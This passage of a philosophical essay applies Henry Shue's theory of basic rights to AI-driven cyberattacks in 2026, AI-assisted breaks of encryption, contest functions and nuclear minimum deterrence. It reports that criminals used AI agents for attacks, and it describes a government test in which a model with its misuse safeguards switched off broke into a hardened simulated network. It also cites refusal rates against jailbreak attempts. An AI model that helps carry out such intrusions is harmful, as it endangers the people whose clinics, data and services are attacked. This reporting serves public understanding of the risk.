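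Shue calls basic rights "the morality of the depths" because they mark a line below which society should let nobody sink. He does not claim that people above the line must have equal shares.

### A fixed right with changing protection

Shue noted in 1980 that there was very little excuse for letting poor people die of malaria, and probably more excuse for letting people die of cancer. He added that this could change, because society owes people more protection as doctors learn to cure more diseases.

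Society can also owe people more protection because a danger has grown. The 2020 edition of *Basic Rights* has a new chapter on how climate change affects water, food and housing. A riverside village that needed no flood wall in 1980 may need a high one today, although the villagers' right to safe homes has not changed. In Sen's terms, the villagers now need more commodities to have the same capability.

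If every household on the street of distrustful neighbours doubled its guards, a relative threshold, such as half the average, would double too. Shue's floor would rise only if the extra guards made attacks more common, more serious or harder to stop. It would also rise if a gang moved in from another town, even though nobody on the street had gained or lost a guard. A powerful neighbour who never threatens anyone may not be a standard threat, though Pettit would still object to the domination.

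### Computer attacks in late 2026

Attacks on computers are a good test of the theory because the danger changed within a few months. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that helps organizations defend their computers, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps on a person's behalf.

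The attackers combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software that security experts had designed to test defences. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, and they cost little to run. But the NCSC said the agents exploited no new weaknesses and that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

Cheaper attacks can make a rare danger common. Suppose an attack on a small clinic would bring in $500. A criminal who has to pay a skilled hacker $2,000 will leave the clinic alone, however poor its defences are. If an agent can do the job for $50, the clinic becomes a profitable target, even though its defences haven't changed.

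Attacks can quickly become more common. In Japan, businesses reported 166 cases of unauthorized access in April, 163 in May and 185 in June, according to *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent data leaks by the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. Businesses reported 303 cases in September and 830 in the first sixteen days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than six a day in the spring.

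These numbers are provisional, and they leave out industries such as finance and telecommunications, which report to other authorities. A company and its contractor may both report the same incident, but double reporting could explain a ninefold rise only if it had become far more common. The commission doesn't mention AI in its summary, but *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. The figures are therefore good evidence that attacks became more common, but they don't show how much of the rise was due to AI.

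It is harder to say how serious the attacks were. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total about twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once. Six incidents each exposed data on more than 10 million people, but most of the reports in October involved 100,000 people or fewer.

The number of people affected is also a poor measure of harm to basic rights. A leaked address is a nuisance for most people, but it can put a woman in physical danger if she is hiding from a violent former husband. An attack that shuts down a hospital or a waterworks directly threatens security or subsistence, while many leaks threaten neither. Those leaks may still violate a right to privacy, and Shue's definition would require a guarantee of that right too, but the argument from basic rights wouldn't apply to them.

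The attacks that the NCSC described in November were common and largely remediable, so the serious ones count as standard threats. A patient could reasonably demand that her clinic follow good security practice, even if nobody would have thought this necessary when attackers ignored small clinics.

### When good practice is not enough

A week later, evidence emerged that good practice might not always be enough. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute, a UK government research organization, published the results of a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In April, a model had become the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

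*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the network followed many best practices and that the NCSC had reviewed its design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 runs that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

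The test conditions favoured the attackers. The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might have noticed the intrusion. The NCSC says that the agents criminals now use are easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be stealthier.

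The NCSC's November statement was about the attacks it had seen so far, so the test does not contradict it. But the test suggests that the same precautions may offer much less protection if criminals obtain models as capable as these without the safeguards. In December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk calculation for all organizations.

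This raises a difficulty for Shue. Suppose criminals do obtain such models, and no defence a clinic can install will keep them out. The threat is then common and serious, but the clinic can't remedy it. If people have rights only against remediable threats, the patients seem to lose their claim to protection because the attackers became too strong, and the minimum they are guaranteed would fall when they needed it most.

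Shue can avoid this conclusion if a threat counts as remediable whenever society can do something about it, even if the victim can't. A government could require developers to keep their safeguards on or to delay releasing a model, and it could prosecute people who resell stolen access. These measures address the source of the threat instead of relying on the clinic to defend itself. They also restrict what the most capable parties may have or do. A theory that starts with a floor can therefore support a cap, or even a limit on the gap, when nothing else will protect people.

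Such restrictions have to come early, because nobody can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download. Shue also doesn't say how much expense or lost benefit a society must accept before it may call a threat irremediable, so he faces the same problem other sufficientarians did in deciding how much to give up for safety.

### Three duties

People often distinguish negative rights, which only require others to leave us alone, from positive rights, which require others to provide something. Shue rejects this distinction. Physical security sounds like a negative right, but guaranteeing it takes police, courts, prisons and taxes. As a post on Oxford University Press's blog puts the point, even "negative" political rights require security, legal and judicial services. Shue thinks that every basic right gives rise to three duties:

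- The duty to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to.
- The duty to protect people from being deprived by others. This includes enforcing the first duty, and also designing institutions so that nobody has a strong incentive to violate it.
- The duty to aid people who have been deprived, whether because others failed in their duties or because of a natural disaster.

In computer attacks, the duty to avoid depriving applies most obviously to the attackers. It is less clear whether it applies to a company that sells a model to the public and doesn't want anyone to misuse it. OpenAI tries to prevent misuse, and reports that in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still didn't refuse about one request in twelve. An answer to one request is not a successful attack,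 and OpenAI also monitors high-risk users, but a persistent attacker can keep trying.

Governments, and organizations that hold people's data or run essential services, have a duty to protect people. Part of that duty is catching criminals. Incentives also matter, because a company that saves money on security may leave its customers to bear most of the losses. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed. A government could make companies pay for the harm caused by neglecting good practice. This would be unfair to a small clinic that couldn't afford the necessary defences, so the government might have to provide them.

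Aid helps people after an attack. A diabetic whose clinic has lost its records still needs insulin that day, and a woman hiding from her former husband may need to move if her address leaks. Preparing aid in advance can also make a threat less serious. If the clinic can restore its records from a separate copy within an hour, an attack that deletes them is no longer much of a danger to the diabetic. A copy doesn't help the woman, because her former husband would still know where she lives.

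### Who can provide the guarantee?

A guarantee of security depends on the institution that enforces it. Helen doesn't need to be as strong as Victor, but she needs a protector who is stronger than he is. Shue's floor therefore allows large gaps between citizens, as long as nobody becomes so powerful that the protector can't restrain them. We can call the difficulty of finding such a protector and making it safe the guarantor problem.

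Sometimes the protector can't reach the threat. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and believed that about three-quarters were linked to states. British police can't arrest a foreign intelligence service. Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, argues that Shue's theory therefore implies a duty to establish a world government. Such a government would need coercive power, which would undermine other rights the theory implies, so society could not guarantee all of them.

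Shue may not need a world government, because better defences can stop many attacks whoever is behind them, and states can sometimes deter one another. But Woodward's dilemma also arises within a single country, since a police force that can defeat Victor could also attack Helen. Even an honest agency can have divided aims. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, a British intelligence agency that also gathers secrets from foreign computers. When such an agency finds a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maker, which makes everyone safer, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying.

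A protector may also be vulnerable or dependent. In October 2026, attackers may have obtained personal data on tens of thousands of Japanese police employees, according to News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses*. Dependence is a subtler weakness. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, presumably with OpenAI's cooperation. A government that can examine a company's models only with the company's consent, or that needs those models for its own defence, will find it hard to impose rules the company strongly opposes.

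Shue's main answer is that political participation is also a basic right. *Wrong about Rights*, a hostile review of his book in Reason, notes that Shue considers participation necessary to guarantee security and subsistence. A benevolent dictator might keep everyone safe and fed, but his subjects would not have a right to security, because they would have no institution through which they could effectively object if he changed his mind.

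This makes a minimum of voice part of a minimum of security. If Axelsen and Nielsen are right that nobody has enough political influence unless shares are nearly equal, then a floor on security may require a limit on the gap in influence. People may need a nearly equal say in how the police and the army operate, even though they don't need equal amounts of protection. Shue could resist this step, since he asks for effective participation rather than equal participation. He would then have to say how much influence is effective against a government that also listens to much more powerful citizens.

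Participation can't solve the whole problem, because citizens usually depend on the government to guarantee their right to participate too. A ruler who can ignore the courts can also cancel an election. The duty to design institutions well helps somewhat. A constitution can divide power so that judges, legislators and regional governments each have a reason to resist a ruler who goes too far, and it can assign the repair of software flaws to an agency that gains nothing from exploiting them. None of these bodies has to be stronger than the whole state, but enough of them have to act together to stop such a ruler.

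In the afterword to the 1996 edition, Shue also considers duties that fall to others by default when those with primary responsibility fail. Other governments might shelter refugees from a state that persecutes them, or help a small country repair its hospitals' computers after an attack. But a government that steps in can choose whom to help, its own voters may object to the cost, and it may be unable to help if the offender is a great power. Voters can remove a minister who neglected their defences against a foreign state's hackers, but not the government that sent them.

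## How fast must a floor rise when the strongest grow stronger?

On Shue's theory, people need more protection when the dangers they face grow, but Shue doesn't say how much more. If Victor's five hundred guards became five thousand, Helen might need a few more guards, ten times as many, or only a better lock. Economists use contest functions to calculate each side's chance of winning from the resources of two or more sides. We can also solve such a function for the resources the weaker side needs to have a given chance. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) applies these functions to wars, elections, strikes, lawsuits and rivalry between siblings.

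### Ratios and differences

The standard contest function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Let x be the weaker side's resources, such as guards, money or speaking time, and let y be the stronger side's. In the simplest version, the weaker side's chance of winning is x/(x + y). For that chance to be at least 25%, x must be at least y/3. If y rises from 30 to 3,000, this floor rises from 10 to 1,000.

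A more general version raises both sides' resources to a power, m, which measures how much being bigger helps. The weaker side's chance of winning is then x^m/(x^m + y^m), and the floor for a 25% chance is y divided by 3^(1/m). The weaker side needs only a ninth of what the stronger side has if m is 0.5, but 69% if m is 3. As m grows without limit, the larger side becomes certain to win, like the larger of two blocs in a vote. Beviá and Corchón (2024), in *Contest Success Functions*, compare contests of this kind to a race, where a little extra effort can win everything. For any m, the floor rises in proportion to y.

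Hirshleifer proposed a difference form as an alternative. The weaker side's chance is 1/(1 + e^(k(y − x))), where x is the weaker side's resources, y is the stronger side's, and k sets how much each unit of the lead counts. With k = 0.1, the weaker side must be within about 11 units of the stronger to have at least a 25% chance, however large both sides are. The floor is therefore about 19 when y is 30, and about 2,989 when y is 3,000. If y is less than about 11, the weaker side has a better than 25% chance even with no resources.

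Hirshleifer thinks the ratio form suits a battle on open ground between well-informed armies whose weapons stay fully effective. He thinks the difference form suits conflicts where there are refuges, information is poor, and the victor gets tired or distracted. In those conditions, a side that doesn't fight may keep something because the victor can't find and seize everything.

The difference form gives odd results for large forces, though. With k = 0.1, an army of 2,900 has about one chance in 22,000 of beating an army of 3,000, whereas the simple ratio form gives it a 49% chance. The difference form is more plausible when the effect of luck doesn't grow with the size of the two sides. For example, if eleven voters are undecided, a bloc can overcome a deficit of ten votes but not twelve, whether the blocs have thirty members or three thousand.

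Hirshleifer allows the result to be either a chance of winning the whole prize or a share of it. The difference matters to someone who needs a minimum. With a 25% chance of keeping her house, Helen could end up with nowhere to live, but a guaranteed quarter of her land might be enough.

A sufficientarian also has to choose what chance of winning to guarantee. In the simple ratio form, a 99% chance requires having 99 times as much as the other side, which is impossible for the weaker side. Two rivals can't both have more than a 50% chance of winning the same prize, and a hundred rivals can't all have more than a 1% chance. In a pure contest, no policy can guarantee everyone better odds than equal shares would give them.

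This limit need not apply to security when defence is easier than attack. Hirshleifer mentions that the two sides' resources could differ in effectiveness, but leaves this out of the formulas. Suppose that one guard defending a house is worth 99 attackers. Then Helen and a neighbour, with five guards each, are both 99% safe at home, whereas nobody has a similar advantage in a contested vote.

Changes in effectiveness can also favour the attacker. If AI made each of Victor's guards ten times as effective in an attack, Helen would need ten times as many guards, even if Victor hired no more.

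### A floor that barely rises

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. A brute-force attacker tries every possible key, and Cook notes in *New RSA number factored* that each additional bit of security doubles the work. About 20 more bits therefore offset a millionfold increase in an attacker's computing power, because doubling the work 20 times multiplies it by about a million. A clinic that was safe with a 100-bit key would be equally safe against the stronger attacker with a 120-bit key, which takes hardly any extra work to use.

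The clinic also has to plan for attackers who could copy its scrambled records now and break the key later. If attackers' computing power doubled every year and the records had to stay secret for 30 years, the clinic would need to add 30 bits to its key today. Adding those bits is still much easier than hiring a billion times as many guards.

Some kinds of encryption need longer keys because attackers have better methods than brute force. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of factoring a known large number into two secret primes. Cook estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is as hard to break as a 74-bit key under brute force, and a 2,048-bit RSA key as hard as a 107-bit one. Over that range, each extra bit of security requires about 36 more bits of RSA key, so offsetting a millionfold increase in computing power takes roughly 700 extra bits, instead of the 20 that are enough when brute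 force is the best attack.

People who don't improve will fall below even a slowly rising floor. In March 1999, the Netscape browser included a 512-bit RSA key belonging to E-Certify, which vouched for the identity of websites. *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) describes breaking that key on a home computer. The minimum for websites is now 2,048 bits, four times as long, but computers have improved by far more than that.

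### When attackers find a better method

The 2026 factoring records mostly show this slow rise. In 2020, a team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that this took the equivalent of one processor core working for about 2,700 years, with the work spread over tens of thousands of machines. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, a member of the 2020 team estimates that RSA-260 requires about three times as much computation as RSA-250.

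Sixteen days later, Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced the factoring of an 896-bit number with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the work ran on idle graphics processors. An unsigned monitoring site, *Is RSA broken?* (2026), attributes the records to faster engineering, not a mathematical breakthrough, which seems right. The 2,048-bit keys in use today are still far out of reach, since Cook estimates that breaking one would take about ten billion times as much work as RSA-260.

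A better method can do more damage than faster machines. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge digital signatures made with them, though keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

Other researchers had already forged RSA signatures without factoring the key, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026). Their technique is practical against 1,024-bit keys, and for some uses it also lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys. An organization that had chosen its key length based on how hard the key was to factor would have had less protection than it thought.

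On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack on some forms of lattice cryptography, which uses grid-like mathematical objects. Lattice cryptography is the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, US standards designed to resist future quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic found the attack with unreleased Claude models. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack exploits the extra structure that makes these systems efficient, but only helps when that structure is far larger than in the standards.

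A simplified calculation shows why cryptographers cared about an attack that doesn't break any system in use. Suppose that breaking a system of size n takes 2^n steps. Against an attacker who can manage 2^100 steps, the system needs a size of about 100. If the attacker becomes a million times more powerful, it needs a size of about 120. Now suppose someone finds a method that takes only n^(log₂ n) steps, which is the general form of Anthropic's result. The system then needs a size of 1,024 against the first attacker and about 1,980 against the second. If an even better method took only n² steps, a system would have to be a thousand times as large to withstand an attacker a million times more powerful. A better method could therefore make the floor rise very quickly instead of slowly as attackers grow stronger, even if it came with no new hardware.

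The standards remain unbroken for now. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that Anthropic's attack on them needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which were already impractical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions. The panel expects the attack to improve, but doesn't know whether that will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), also remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

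This reassurance doesn't cover all the encryption now in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government but did not publish the details. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that some experts suspect a widely used family of methods based on elliptic curves, but this is unconfirmed. Patients who don't know which methods are weak can hardly tell whether their clinic has enough protection.

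A longer key may not help someone whose encryption method has failed. CIRG recommends combining methods with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that their owners can replace a method quickly. A minimum of encryption therefore has to include the ability to switch methods. This could be hard for a small clinic with old software, given that even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027.

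### Four kinds of floor

We can now sort goods by how the floor changes as the stronger side grows. In the table, the slowly rising floor goes up by one unit each time y doubles. The last two rows use the simple ratio form and the difference form with k = 0.1.

| Floor | When y is 30 | When y is 3,000 | Example from security | Example from voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 | 10 | Doses of a vaccine against a disease | Evidence that proves a factual mistake to a fair judge |
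| Slowly rising | 10 | About 17 | Bits of key against brute force | Bits of key in a signature that shows a petition is genuine |
| Proportional | 10 | 1,000 | Guards in a fight on open ground | Minutes in a debate where each side's share of the time sways the audience |
| Gap-dependent | 19 | 2,989 | Guards where the losers have places to hide | Members of a bloc when a few voters are undecided |

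Each time the stronger side doubles, the weaker side has to do nothing, add one unit, double as well, or add as many units as the stronger side added, depending on the type of floor. The last of these, the gap-dependent floor, becomes the most demanding. Under it, the weaker side at first needs less than two-thirds of what the stronger side has, but by the end it needs more than 99%.

Frankfurt's doctrine works well for goods whose floor is fixed or rises slowly, because the strongest can pull far ahead while everyone else still has enough. Nuclear deterrence may be one of these goods, if a state needs only a certain number of warheads to survive an attack. The other two floors in the table, however, amount to limits on the gap. One limits the ratio to three to one, and the other limits the difference to 11 units.

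Maintaining a proportional floor by helping the weak can also be very expensive. Suppose each of a million people must be able, on their own, to hold off the strongest person, and that this takes a third of that person's strength. If the strongest person hires three more guards, the government has to provide about a million more to keep everyone at the floor.

Some goods have more than one kind of floor. The teacher needs 10 minutes to set out an argument at the public meeting however long the developer speaks, so that floor is fixed. But the floor for influencing the audience may be proportional to the developer's time. If it is a third of that time, the teacher needs 5 minutes to influence the audience when the developer speaks for 15, and 60 when the developer speaks for 180.

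### Finding out which kind a case is

Comparing contests of different sizes can help distinguish proportional floors from gap-dependent ones. *New contest success functions* (2014) recounts how the economist Stergios Skaperdas derived different contest functions from two properties. Under scale invariance, multiplying everyone's resources by the same number doesn't change anyone's chances. Under translation invariance, adding the same amount to everyone's resources doesn't change them. If a side with 1,000 does as well against 3,000 as a side with 10 does against 30, the floor is probably proportional. If a side needs 2,980 to do that well against 3,000, the floor is probably gap-dependent.

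A fixed floor is easier to recognize, because people who have the minimum do equally well however strong the other side becomes. For example, the city that put mistakes in volunteers' files could test for a fixed floor by varying the quality of its own lawyers and checking whether claimants with the same help still got the mistakes corrected. The floor would be rising slowly if the same small addition to the weaker side's resources offset every doubling of the stronger side's.

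Evidence from small contests can be misleading. A side with 20 units of resources has about a 40% chance against a side with 30 in both the simple ratio form and the difference form with k = 0.04. If both sides' resources grow tenfold, the weaker side's chance stays at 40% in the ratio form but falls below 2% in the difference form. A government that had seen only the small contests could badly misjudge how much help people would need after AI multiplied both sides' resources.

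Estimating contest functions from real cases is also difficult, and part of the survey *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) covers this problem. One obstacle is that people choose how much effort to make. If a developer hires expensive lawyers only for cases it expects to lose, expensive lawyers may look useless in the records. Researchers can avoid this in experiments where they decide what each side gets, such as bargaining between two AI agents.

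Encryption is harder to classify because nobody can test it against attacks that nobody has thought of. The main evidence that a floor rises slowly is that many capable people have tried to break the system and failed. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to report which systems their models broke, which ones they failed to break, and how much effort went into the failed attempts.

### Coalitions, surrender and rules

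Contest functions can include more than two sides, but they don't predict who will join forces. Suppose Helen and three neighbours have ten guards each. If all four fight for themselves, Helen's chance of winning is 25%, whatever m is. If the other three unite against her and m is 1, her chance is still 10 in 40. But if m is 3, so that larger forces have a greater advantage, it falls to 1,000 in 28,000, or less than 4%.

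Coalitions can also protect the weak. Fifty households with ten guards each could match Victor's five hundred if they fought together. But they might not, since each household might prefer to leave the fighting to the others. Hausken's *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* includes this collective action problem in a model where group members also compete with one another for what the group wins.

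People may also choose not to use the resources they have. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and k is 0.04. The first side does best by committing about 66 units, and the second by committing nothing and accepting about a 7% chance of winning. Similarly, a developer may stand to gain much more from a building project than each resident would lose. Giving every resident 10 minutes at the meeting would then achieve little, because most would reasonably stay at home. A representative whose job was to attend might serve them better.

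In the ratio form, by contrast, both sides always commit some resources. If neither had any guards, each would have an even chance, and either could guarantee victory by hiring a single guard. Helping the weaker side may therefore start a race. If a city gives Helen more guards, Victor may hire more too, and the floor rises again.

Rules can stop this by changing what resources achieve. A time limit at the public meeting prevents the developer from buying a larger share of the discussion, and a court that decides on the evidence can turn a proportional floor into a fixed one. But if Victor can choose the judges, Helen will need more than evidence on her side. She will have to compete with him over who appoints the judges, and his greater resources will count again.

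## Can a weak state be secure with a small deterrent?

A contest function gives each side's chance of winning, but a state can deter a nuclear war without being able to win it. It only has to threaten enough damage in retaliation to outweigh what the attacker would gain. Under a policy of minimum deterrence, a state holds only enough retaliatory force to do this, however large the attacker's arsenal. France has followed a policy of this kind for decades. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), France has about 290 warheads and Russia probably has about 4,400.

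A small force might be enough because its targets are cities. Leitenberg (2026) points out in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* that cities can't move, so the number of warheads needed to destroy undefended cities is roughly constant. If Russia doubled its arsenal, Moscow would be as easy to destroy as before. This makes minimum deterrence the best historical case for a floor of power that doesn't depend on matching a rival.

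### How much destruction is enough?

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, tried to quantify how much damage a deterrent must be able to inflict. His standard was "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy a set share of Soviet society. That share was at first 25 to 30% of the population and two-thirds of industry, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog about nuclear policy. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the subject puts it at 20 to 25% of the population and half of industry. In a 1967 speech, *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said that 400 warheads delivered to the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry.

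These numbers had limited influence on the size of the force. McNamara decided on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, while the Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, later wrote that McNamara had picked a number Congress would find acceptably large and could not have shown that it was strategically necessary. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020) describes a memorandum to President Kennedy in which McNamara also rejected "minimum deterrence" based on submarine missiles. Assured destruction therefore set a very high minimum.

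President Nixon replaced it in 1969 with "strategic sufficiency". Arms Control Wonk (2013) explains that the term was meant to placate hawks, who wanted superiority, while Nixon negotiated with the Soviet Union. The first criterion in the National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969) was high confidence that the United States could deter a surprise attack by retaliating. Despite its name, sufficiency also included a limit on the gap, because another criterion was that the Soviets should not be able to do significantly more damage to American cities and industry than they would suffer themselves. The State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* repeats this criterion.

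Time's *Nixon's World* reports that Nixon still thought small numerical advantages had little military relevance. His later defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was more concerned about them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger’s Limited Nuclear Options* quotes him demanding "essential equivalence" between American and Soviet forces. He worried that Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos, a reason that anyone who favours a minimum could accept. But he also wanted the United States to be seen to have as wide a range of options as the Soviet Union, and a country can lose that standing without becoming easier to attack.

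### Deterring the strong

French strategists speak of deterrence of the strong by the weak. One of them, General Pierre Gallois, argued that the damage France threatened only had to exceed what France was worth to an attacker. If Soviet leaders would have given up at most five cities to conquer France, the ability to destroy six was enough, no matter how many warheads the Soviet Union had. The French defence ministry's *La dissuasion nucléaire française* still rejects parity with other nuclear powers on similar grounds. France always keeps at least one armed submarine at sea. Macron (2026) says in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République* that a single submarine carries as much explosive power as all the bombs that fell on Europe in the Second World War.

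China's leaders thought even less was enough. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) recounts that Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. In the 1980s, China's leaders judged their force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and they stopped building missiles and producing material for warheads. China had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, but the two countries were then on good terms. So China's minimum depended on who its main adversary was, but it didn't require as many weapons as that adversary had.

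Nobody attacked France or China with nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence that their small arsenals deterred an attack, because France was an American ally and China was a quasi-ally after the early 1970s. A few bombs were not enough on their own to prevent nuclear threats. The Soviet Union made such threats against China in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. Wu, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, says that the superpowers began to believe in China's ability to retaliate only after it deployed the new DF-3 missile in the mid-1970s. China's own leaders were not confident of that ability until the mid-1980s.

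### How many warheads arrive?

A state can retaliate only with the weapons that survive an attack. The number of warheads that reach their targets is the number it owns, times the share that survives, times the share of survivors that gets through the attacker's defences. Suppose a state has 200 warheads, 10% survive, and 70% of the survivors get through. Then 14 arrive. If better detection cuts survival to 2%, fewer than 3 arrive, and the state would need 1,000 warheads for 14 to arrive.

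The size of the necessary arsenal also depends heavily on how many warheads have to arrive:

| Warheads that must arrive | Arsenal needed if 10% survive | Arsenal needed if 2% survive |
|---|---|---|
| 4, the number Mao mentioned | About 57 | About 286 |
| 14 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 400, the number McNamara mentioned | About 5,700 | About 28,600 |

An attacker's extra weapons affect this calculation only if they help to destroy the weaker state's warheads on the ground or in flight. Russia could add a thousand warheads aimed at French cities without making France's submarines any easier to find. But if every doubling of an attacker's spending on satellites and accurate missiles halved the share of warheads that survived, the weaker state would have to double its arsenal each time. The minimum arsenal it needed would then be proportional to the attacker's spending, even though the damage it had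 to be able to inflict stayed the same.

The attacker's missile defences can be even more expensive for the weaker state to overcome. In the example, 20 warheads survive and the defences stop 6 of them. If the attacker learns to stop 10 more, the weaker state needs 30 warheads to survive, so at 10% survival it must build 100 extra. Decoys may be cheaper.

Hiding weapons may be cheaper still. If the state put 20 of its 200 warheads on a submarine that nobody could find, 14 would reach their targets even if the other 180 were all destroyed. Hiding those 20 would be as effective as building 800 new ones. But the state could lose all 20 at once if the attacker found the submarine.

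### Are the weapons becoming easier to find?

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think that weapons are becoming much harder to protect from attack. States have mainly relied on hardening, such as putting missiles in concrete silos, and concealment, such as moving them around on trucks. *The New Era of Counterforce* argues that accurate weapons have undermined hardening and better remote sensing has undermined concealment. A silo that can withstand a near miss may not withstand a direct hit, and a truck is no longer hidden if satellites and drones can follow it.

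Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines are in danger. This is an important gap in Lieber and Press's argument, since submarines are the best way yet found to hide nuclear weapons. But the objection is less reassuring for weaker states, whose submarines may be noisier and fewer.

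China's experience suggests that a state can deter others even if its weapons are quite vulnerable. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in all three cases. Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. Its leaders rely on "first strike uncertainty", meaning that an attacker can't be confident of destroying all of China's nuclear weapons.

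The earlier example of a state with 200 warheads and a 2% survival rate shows why this might work. Each warhead has a 1.4% chance of arriving. If their chances are independent, an attacker would still have about a 94% chance of being hit by at least one. To be 99% sure of not being hit, the attacker would have to cut the survival rate to about one in 14,000.

In reality, the chances are not independent, because someone who discovers how to track one truck has probably discovered how to track them all. This is the main reason to worry about AI, which could combine satellite images, radio signals and other data faster than human analysts can. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn warned in a 2018 paper for RAND, an American research organization, that a state might panic if it merely believed its rival had such a system. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI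 was unlikely to end mutual deterrence, because an attacker would need near-certainty of finding and destroying everything at once.

There is little public evidence about how well AI does this. Kristensen and Korda say it already contributes to many nuclear command systems, but they assume it is used mainly for support work, such as predicting maintenance and running training simulations, rather than for targeting or launch decisions. AI may also help the side that is hiding, for example by designing better decoys. States therefore have a reason to insure against losing their deterrents to AI, though the evidence doesn't show that they have lost them yet.

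### China and France raise their floors

China seems to want a large margin of safety. It had about 290 warheads in 2019 and about 620 in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier, Kristensen and Korda estimate. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, put the number at about 600 in July. The US Defense Department expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Zhang writes that China has built some 320 silos for long-range missiles since 2020. It now has more launchers for such missiles than either Russia or the United States, though far fewer warheads.

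Zhang thinks China's standard has stayed the same while its main adversary has changed. After 2011, China's leaders came to see the United States as the main threat, and feared that accurate American weapons and missile defences could leave them unable to strike back. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) had anticipated in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that American capabilities might strongly pressure China to expand its force. On this account, the build-up is an example of a state applying the warhead calculation.

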